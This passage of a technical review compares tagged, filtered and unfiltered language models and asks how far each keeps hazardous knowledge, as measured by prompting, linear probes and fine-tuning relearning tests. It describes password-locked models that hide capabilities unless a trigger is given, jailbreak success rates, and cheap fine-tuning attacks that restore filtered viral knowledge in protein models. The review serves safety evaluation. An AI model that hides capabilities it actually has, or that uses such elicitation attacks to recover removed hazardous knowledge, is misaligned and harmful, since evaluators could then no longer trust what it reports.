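| Three flagged examples, related facts | 60 | 58 | 45 | 0.87 |

The botany examples add two points to every model's score, so they help only with the format. Compared with using no examples, the flagged examples with other facts add 14 points to the tagged model's score but only three to each of the others. Most of the 14 points must therefore come from knowledge that the tagged model already had but did not use when it assigned the bad tag a low probability. Examples with related facts raise all three scores further, the filtered model's most. The fraction of knowledge retained hardly changes, but it becomes less precise because the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrinks from 22 points to 15.

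The subtraction can overestimate retained knowledge. A filtered model may learn less from the same examples because it lacks the vocabulary to understand them, like Rathi and Radford's models that interpreted "a cold" as a low temperature. Part of the tagged model's advantage would then come from understanding the examples better. Using examples that state no relevant facts keeps this error small.

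None of these experiments tested tagged, filtered and unfiltered models on the same untagged prompts about flagged facts. The personal-data models of Korbak and colleagues could be used for a simple version of this test. An experimenter could take email addresses from documents the filter had removed, put other addresses from such documents in the prompt as examples, and compare the probabilities each model assigns to the real address and to an invented one of the same form. The invented address would control for the effect of the pattern in the prompt, since that pattern probably explains the placeholder addresses in the adversarial tests. Models with 124 million parameters will have memorised few addresses that occurred only once, so the test would have to use addresses that appear many times in the corpus.

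## Tests by probing

Prompting reveals a model's knowledge only if the model expresses it in its output. A probe instead reads activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The probe needs no tag and leaves the weights unchanged, so an experimenter can run the same test on tagged, filtered and unfiltered models.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B each vector has 4,096 numbers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four steps:

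1. Collect labelled texts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.
2. Run the model on each text, record the vectors after one chosen layer, and average them over the last eight tokens.
3. Fit a linear classifier to these averages. For an averaged vector $x$ it computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$, and fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until unsafe texts score high and safe ones low.
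4. Score texts that were not used for fitting.

The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos held out whole groups of matching prompts at a time, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing which words appeared in the unsafe ones.

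### What a high score leaves open

A probe has its own training data, so it may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a model's vectors preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information even from models with random weights.

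The probe may also pick up on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probe accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a second classifier on only the prompt's text, broken into short sequences of letters. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on prompts from other collections. On those prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

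Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. A probe's score is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do.

### Random labels, code length and the filtered model

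Hewitt and Liang use a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their main example, the probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assign a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The model can't have learned random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

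A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. In one model, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A comparison between a tagged and a filtered model could reverse in the same way.

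Random labels are harder to use for toxicity. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. Words recur in the test set with the random labels they had in training, but sentences usually don't recur. One solution is to shuffle the real labels within groups of examples that share a feature the probe may be using as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among activations at the same token position, because a probe may be using position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For toxicity, an experimenter could shuffle labels among comments on the same topic.

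The control score also depends on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Subtracting the control score therefore removes some of the model's contribution as well as the probe's.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs. They imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. In their online version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue in this way. With $K$ possible labels and $S-1$ rounds of training, the total length is

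$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 comments, each toxic or not, and the first 100 labels cost one bit each. If a probe on one model gives every right label a probability of 0.9 from then on, the other 900 cost 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. On a second model, the probe gives the right labels only 0.6 for the next 400 comments and reaches 0.9 for the last 500. The total is then 471 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first model's activations make the distinction easier to learn.

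Voita and Titov found such differences in real probes. On one layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% accurate on random ones, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302).

The most useful control for a tagged model is the same probe fitted separately to a filtered model, with the same texts and fitting procedure but new weights. Tsatsos could reuse a probe unchanged on later versions of a base model, although the direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. But models trained separately from scratch have no common coordinates, so a probe fitted to one would give arbitrary outputs on the other. When each model has its own probe, each probe can use cues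 in the wording, and subtracting the filtered model's score from the tagged model's cancels most of their effect.

### Probes on models trained with 4chan text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 mixed with text from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the training set grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

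Each probe was fitted to one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. Olmo-1B has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so each model had 384 probes. The probes used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity. Four fifths of the texts were used to fit the probes and the rest to test them.

Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The improvement was larger among the best heads. Li and colleagues also fitted probes to whole layers and looked for the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the direction of the best probe. They counted about 6 toxic words for the model without 4chan text and 11 for the model with it.

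The 4chan text carried no tags, so the experiment compares training with the text to training without it. These two conditions set the ends of the scale for recognising toxicity, but their scores are only about one point apart, too close to place a tagged model between them reliably. Some of the difference may also come from the extra 5.6 billion tokens.

To explain the result, Li and colleagues trained a toy model to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, so some features had to share directions. They measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as they added data. In a model trained only on clean text, the direction for toxicity might similarly overlap with the directions for unrelated concepts.

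The experiment tests this idea by steering the model during generation, shifting the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity. If the output changes, the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe score alone can't establish. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, followed by the loss on ordinary web text.

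| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at nearly the same loss. The results for stronger steering are less clear because it damaged the 4chan model's language more. At about equal loss, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 and 13.3), but the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen.

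Steering also helped against an attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model, so the 4chan model's better internal representation gave it little protection by itself. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model.

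Li and colleagues also tested two forms of tagging as alternatives. One added a numerical toxicity score to the training text, and the other added a sentence labeling the text as toxic or not. When prompted for harmless text, the two models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The 4chan model with weak steering did better on all three measures. The comparison covers only output and loss, because the published probe results don't include the tagged models.

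### Separation in tagged models

Probe results for tagged models come from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). They used the methods of Maini and colleagues, including the scattered warning tokens, to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and until then the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, so it is a filtered model. One series of models used rewritten unsafe text, refusals and warning tokens as interventions, and the other left out the warning tokens.

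Sam and colleagues trained each probe on final-layer activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web documents, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and repeated the procedure five times. They report the AUC values only in charts. Starting the intervention earlier slightly improved the separation of safe from unsafe text without warning tokens, and improved it more with them. The model tagged from the beginning separated the two best.

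This is the closest available comparison of tagged and filtered models by probing, and the tagged model recognises unsafe text better. It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the tag. A model that starts on the modified mixture at 0% of training trains on 600 billion tokens of it, compared with only 240 billion for one that starts at 60%. As in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, the data with warning tokens probably also contained more of the original unsafe text.

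The way models predict tokens is another reason to expect a high score. To predict the next token, a model computes a logit for each vocabulary entry as a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, usually after rescaling them. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of activations. Training a model to predict a warning token in unsafe passages therefore trains a linear detector of unsafe text, which the probe partly recovers. The first and thirteenth layers showed similar trends with weaker separation, so the effect isn't confined to the output.

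Better separation did not always mean safer behaviour. With ordinary sampling, the base models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training complied least with harmful requests, and the filtered model complied most. Under Safe Beam Search, which uses the probability of the warning token, the model trained with tags from the beginning was the safest. So the tagged model's ability to recognise unsafe text affected its output mainly when the decoding method used that ability.

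TriviaQA accuracy, the one hint about factual knowledge in the capability tests, was 12.7% with a start at 0%, 10.0% at 20%, 5.8% at 60% and 6.0% for the filtered model. The difference can't be attributed to tags or to flagged facts, because the questions cover general trivia and models with an early start also trained on more rewritten text.

### Recognition without generation

Wang and colleagues tested their method, SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate"), on Reddit text. One version dropped the loss on toxic sentences, and a second penalised the model for giving high probability to the most clearly toxic words. Probes trained on the second version also recognised toxic comments better than probes trained on the normally trained model.

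Training another model on only the harmless sentences from the toxic documents did not improve its recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences and not from familiarity with Reddit. A smaller experiment varied the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens, and recognition rose with the amount. Without the loss on toxic text, the toxicity of the output rose much less than under normal training. Probe scores can therefore change almost independently of flagged output, and a high score does not indicate that a model would write the text.

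Another of their experiments comes closer to testing factual knowledge. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short texts about invented authors, either normally or without computing the loss on the authors' names, and then asked the model questions about those authors.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Normal loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
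| Penalty on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The model trained without loss on names rarely wrote an author's name but answered many questions about the authors. It kept $(20.8-3.5)/(28.2-3.5) \approx 0.70$ of the gain in correct answers from normal training. Searching its output for the names would have greatly underestimated what it had learned about the authors. But the model was trained with normal loss on the facts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn facts it was never trained to predict.

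### Viral signals in a filtered genome model

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) applied probes to Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers filtered the training data to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. Wei and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version using BioRiskEval, their set of tests for hazardous abilities.

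One test is to predict how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. The model's own probabilities ranked the mutations almost at random. Their average rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.034, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A linear probe fitted on 5,600 mutations and tested on about 148,500 others reached 0.159, comparable to the score of a protein model whose developers had not removed viral data.

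The other test is about how lethal influenza strains are in mice. A probe fitted on only 37 strains predicted the lethality of 332 others with a correlation of up to 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, served as a control for the same probes. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on lethality, which puts Llama's correlations at about 0.10 and 0.26. The probes on Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on each task, probably by using simple regularities in the sequences, such as the similarity of related strains. The rest of Evo 2's correlation may come from general biology it learned from permitted genomes. The comparison doesn't include an unfiltered Evo 2, so it can't show how much more the viral data would have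 added.

Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours on one H100 graphics processor, raised the correlation of the model's own mutation rankings from 0.034 to 0.164 but barely changed the probe scores. Wei and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted the sequences of viruses left out of the fine-tuning data. After 50 steps (0.72 hours) on related species, it predicted a new species of the same genus about as well as harmless DNA from its pretraining. Fine-tuning helped much less with a new genus. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 20%, but in another, 2,000 steps did not improve it significantly.

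Wei and colleagues stress that the correlations are modest and don't amount to a real-world threat. The main point for the comparison with tagging is that a filtered model's score depends on the method of elicitation. The filtered genome model scored 0.034 without a probe and 0.16 with one, so a tagged model that scored 0.16 with the same probe would not have shown more knowledge.

### A probe for removed facts

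The toxicity and safety probes test whether a model separates categories of text. A model can do this without having learned any flagged facts, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did when they recognised medical text. BioRiskEval's probes predict measured quantities, which is closer to testing knowledge, but a probe can estimate these quantities from general patterns. A probe for removed facts has to distinguish true statements from equally plausible false ones.

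Gekhman and colleagues' probes suit this test. The experimenter gives the model a question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe uses the model's activations to score whether the answer is correct. For flagged content, each question should concern a fact that appears only in documents the filter removed. The wrong answers should match the right one in length, style and type, so if the right answer is an enzyme, the wrong ones are also enzymes. The result is the quantity $K$ defined earlier, for which chance is 50%.

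The experimenter can fit the probe on facts from a permitted subject, such as botany, and test it on flagged facts. The probe then learns what a correct answer looks like in the activations without training on any flagged answers. This may fail if a tagged model represents flagged text differently, so the experimenter should also fit a second probe on some flagged facts and test it on unrelated flagged facts. A classifier given only the text should score near 50% on the same pairs of correct and wrong answers, because a higher score would mean the wrong answers are too easy to spot.

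As an invented example, suppose the unfiltered model scored 80% on such pairs, the tagged model 76% and the filtered model 55%. Retained knowledge would be $(76-55)/(80-55) = 0.84$, regardless of how well the three models recognised toxic comments. With 1,000 independent pairs, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 4-point difference between the tagged and unfiltered models would be only about twice its own standard error.

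A low score would still not prove that the fact is missing. Probes measure what a model computes for a particular prompt, and a fact can be stored in the weights without being active, as the grammar rules apparently were in Higuchi and colleagues' models after five tokens. A tagged model's flagged facts might be equally hard to find if the question doesn't make the bad tag probable.

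## Tests by small fine-tuning runs

Prompts and probes can both miss a fact that a model has stored but does not use on a particular question. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, is another way to find it. A model that has already stored the fact should need only a few examples to start using it, because it doesn't have to learn the fact first. If a tagged model starts using the fact after far less fine-tuning than a filtered model, it had probably stored the fact before fine-tuning.

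### Why stored knowledge should return quickly

When text has no tag, a model pretrained with tags averages its predictions over the two possible tags. Fine-tuning on flagged text can therefore lower the model's loss either by teaching it the facts in that text or by making the bad tag more probable. If the bad tag becomes more probable, the model draws more on everything it learned from flagged text in pretraining, including facts that are not in the fine-tuning text.

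A filtered model has to learn the flagged facts one by one. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography dataset, for example, learning one random birth date doesn't help a model learn the next. Real flagged facts are less random, so a filtered model can infer some of them from others, but it still has to learn most of their content.

A filtered model may improve quickly at first because fine-tuning also teaches it the subject's vocabulary, the style of the texts and the form of the questions, which all help with facts it hasn't trained on. A fast early rise in the tagged model's score is therefore weak evidence of stored knowledge unless the filtered model's score rises more slowly.

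### A protocol for relearning cost

The tagged, filtered and unfiltered models all go through the same procedure:

1. Divide the flagged facts into two groups. Fine-tune on text about one group only, and test on both.
2. Use the same text for all three models, but search for the best learning rate for each model separately.
3. Repeat every run with several random seeds, which change the order of the examples.
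4. Score the models often, especially in the first steps, and plot the score against the amount of training.
5. Read off how much training each model needs to reach a target score chosen in advance.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low for a model, the test underestimates what that model learned in pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore gives each model the learning rate and schedule that reach the target with the fewest tokens, as a competent attacker would. It averages its main results over three fine-tuning seeds.

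Frequent scoring matters because a tagged model may recover almost at once. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) scored most of their models every 500 steps. Their two smallest models had already recovered by the first check, so the study can only give an upper limit on how much fine-tuning those models needed.

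One test measures how much fine-tuning data a model needs to reach a target score. A natural target is the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, so that the unfiltered model needs no data and the amount the filtered model needs marks the other end of the scale. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune every model on the same 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This shows how far an attacker with little data would get, but not how much data the attacker would need to recover everything.

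### Telling elicitation from teaching

The two groups of facts in the protocol separate elicitation from teaching. If fine-tuning on one group also improves answers about the other, the new answers can't have come from the fine-tuning text. The following scores are invented, and the test questions cover both groups after 50 steps of training on one of them:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Facts in the training text | Facts not in it |
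|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50 | 58 | 53 |
| Tagged | 36 | 57 | 51 |
| Filtered | 28 | 45 | 31 |

The filtered model gains 17 points on the facts in the fine-tuning text and only 3 on other facts, so nearly all of its improvement is new learning. The tagged model gains 15 points on those other facts. The unfiltered and filtered models each gain only 3 on them, presumably from practice with the question format, so about 12 points of the tagged model's gain are elicited knowledge. The tagged model's retained knowledge of these facts rises from $(36-28)/(50-28) \approx 0.36$ to $(51-31)/(53-31) \approx 0.91$.

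Allen-Zhu and Li split their invented people this way. Real facts are harder to separate. If two facts come from the same paper, training on one may let the model infer the other, so splitting by document or by subject is safer.

Fine-tuning on harmless text avoids the problem. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned tagged models this way, but they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests and did not test the models' knowledge.

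### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password. The password was usually the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Without it, the model learned to copy the answers of a much weaker model, such as one with a billion parameters. Four fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to do well only with the right one.

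The tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on correct answers to a separate set of problems. They measured the models' scores on a third set.

On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration for many passes often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. The right choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, while a whole program shows in detail what kind of answer the model should give.

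The MMLU result is also relevant to few-shot prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues locked that model using prompts that included a correctly answered question, so it learned to answer badly despite the example. Fine-tuning on correct answers still unlocked it.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. On the code explanations, even high-quality reference answers left a large gap, but the gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate. An experimenter who fine-tunes a tagged model on poor answers could similarly underestimate what it knows.

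### Transfer to other subjects and learning from rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on others. In mathematics, performance in the other domains recovered as fully as after training on a mixture of all domains. The same was usually true on MMLU, though it varied with the domain. They locked another model on both programming and mathematics, and training on one of the two restored performance on both.

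Demonstrations from one MMLU subject do not contain the answers to questions about another, so recovery across subjects is evidence that fine-tuning elicited knowledge the model already had. This is the closest these experiments come to testing facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. However, the experiments had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so they can't show how much of the gain came from practice with multiple-choice questions.

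Transfer was about as strong when each domain had its own password. This suggests that even if a developer tags virology and cyberattacks separately, fine-tuning the model on virology could also expose the cyberattack content. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that correct answers in general remain more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject.

An experimenter who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise a right answer can train the model with rewards instead. One such method is expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model generated 640 answers and was then fine-tuned on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and code explanations, but only if the locked model's visible answers were good enough at the start. On mathematics, a model locked to imitate the billion-parameter model produced too few correct solutions to learn from, and a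 model locked to output random tokens didn't recover.

This limitation is serious for rare facts. If a tagged model gave the right answer without its tag once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 answers would have only about a 6% chance of containing a correct one. A failed reinforcement learning run would then be weak evidence of what the model had stored.

### How a password differs from a tag

In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models while training them from scratch, which is why they compare it to the conditional models of Korbak and colleagues. The toy models had 18 million parameters and learned to apply sequences of simple functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four digits. All of the functions worked when the input began with the right password token, but half of them left the digits unchanged without it.

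Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had first learned the functions normally and acquired the lock in fine-tuning, though the total was still small. Models locked with more fine-tuning were also harder to unlock. A tag present throughout pretraining may therefore make knowledge harder to unlock than a password added afterwards, but a toy task with 32 functions gives little idea of how much harder.

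In other respects, a tag should be easier to overcome. The locked models trained on weak answers to the same kinds of questions the researchers later tested them on. After the good tag, a tagged model mostly trains on other subjects rather than on wrong answers about virology, so nothing in its training directly contradicts the flagged facts. Its prompts also contain clues to the tag, whereas a coding problem doesn't indicate whether a password should accompany it.

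Unlocking may also work differently for facts than for skills. The 7-billion-parameter models had trained on programming and mathematics throughout ordinary pretraining, without a password, and half of the examples in the locking data then reinforced these skills with strong answers. A flagged fact, by contrast, may occur in a handful of documents, all marked with the bad tag. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be less salient in realistic models, which would make them harder to unlock. Their results show that a few demonstrations can undo the effect of a text cue, but recovering tagged biology may take a different number.

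### Fifty steps against 350

The amount of fine-tuning a model needs to relearn a subject is hard to interpret without comparison models known to have, or to lack, that knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide both kinds for biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens.

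Their own method, selective gradient masking, keeps labelled text in the corpus, as tagging does, but uses the label to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology. The training step then depended on the label:

- On text labelled as biology, the whole network made the prediction, but only the reserved weights changed.
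- On some of the other text, the program switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining text, which might include unrecognised biology, training was normal.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the model's reserved weights to zero. They then fine-tuned it and several other models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each matched the biology loss of a model trained on all the data.

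| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used for comparison, left much of the knowledge in the weights, and 50 steps of fine-tuning restored it. The filtered models needed about seven times as many steps. The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed roughly two thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth. Also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science added only 25 steps.

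Under the same conditions, a tagged model that recovered in about 50 steps would resemble a model whose knowledge was only suppressed, while one that needed about 300 would resemble a model that never had it. But hiding knowledge behind a tag works differently from scrambling internal representations, and a tagged model could recover in fewer than 50 steps. These figures also measure loss on biology text, not performance on tests of dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on such tests.

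Selective gradient masking worked well even when some labels were missing. In a smaller experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled Spanish had trained the reserved weights, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. A tagged model might similarly associate unlabelled virology with the bad tag, but nobody has measured this.

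### Removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects and larger models in a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module but trains the shared weights only part of the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of the model's ability to predict virology text.

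They measure this ability by comparing each model with a baseline trained on all the text. If $L(s)$ is the baseline's loss on a subject after $s$ training steps, the compute ratio of a model $M$ is

$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell_M$ is the model's loss on that subject and $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ the final loss of the baseline. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. This resembles the effective compute of Rathi and Radford, but it uses the progress of a single training run instead of a series of runs.

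The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The half million tokens of fine-tuning text were a little over 1% of the baseline's training text in each subject. The filtered models and those with their modules deleted resisted this fine-tuning about equally well. But fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible.

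An attacker would not need fine-tuning if the module were still in place. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's contribution from zero to one restores the ability to the baseline's level. Switching on a module, like supplying a bad tag, gives access to knowledge already in the weights. But a tagged model has no separate part that a developer could delete before release, as they can with a module.

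The experiments also covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a fixed half a million tokens restored less of the removed ability in larger models. Part of this trend follows from the design, because the fixed amount is a smaller share of the sensitive text that a larger baseline trained on. At 20 training tokens per parameter, with sensitive text equal to 1% of the general text, the smallest baseline trained on about 2.5 million tokens per subject and the largest on about 250 million. Half a million tokens is 20% of the first amount and 0.2% of the second. A tagged model would be a useful comparison, because the amount of fine-tuning it needs shouldn't grow in the same way if fine-tuning only has to make the bad tag more probable.

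Larger models still predicted the removed subjects better in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary. They measured only loss and ran each of the two largest sizes once. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any Claude model.

### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

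Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering in protein models. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in the ones that are hidden. The group trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on about 315 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The researchers then fine-tuned each filtered model on the removed viral sequences and recorded when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size.

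The cost is in exaFLOPs, or $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The ranges come from the gaps between checks.

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

At the largest size, full recovery on viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The models needed at most 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of pretraining. As a small side effect, the loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters, while the loss on viral proteins fell by about 0.4.

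Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering protein data is not durable, while *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered language models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. These conclusions differ more than the costs of the attacks do. Maiwald and colleagues consider the protein models fragile because an attacker can afford the 80 dollars that the attack costs, but they estimate that one of the long attacks on the language models would cost about 50 dollars. *Deep Ignorance* considers the language models resistant because unlearning is much easier to undo than filtering, and because the filtered models still had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones after the attack.

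The fine-tuning data probably explain much of the difference in recovery. Maiwald and colleagues had the exact sequences that were removed, and they trained on up to four times as many tokens as the attacks on the language models used. Proteins from the same viral family also resemble each other, so training on some helps a model predict the rest. Answering test questions about hazardous biology requires particular facts, and learning one may not help with another. Most viral protein sequences are public, but someone attacking a language model may have to find or write suitable text. The estimate of 80 dollars leaves out the cost of collecting data.

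The protein models also show that improvement on material left out of fine-tuning isn't necessarily evidence that a model already knew that material. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the strictly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The model had not trained on viral proteins in pretraining either, so the gain came from becoming better at the task in general.

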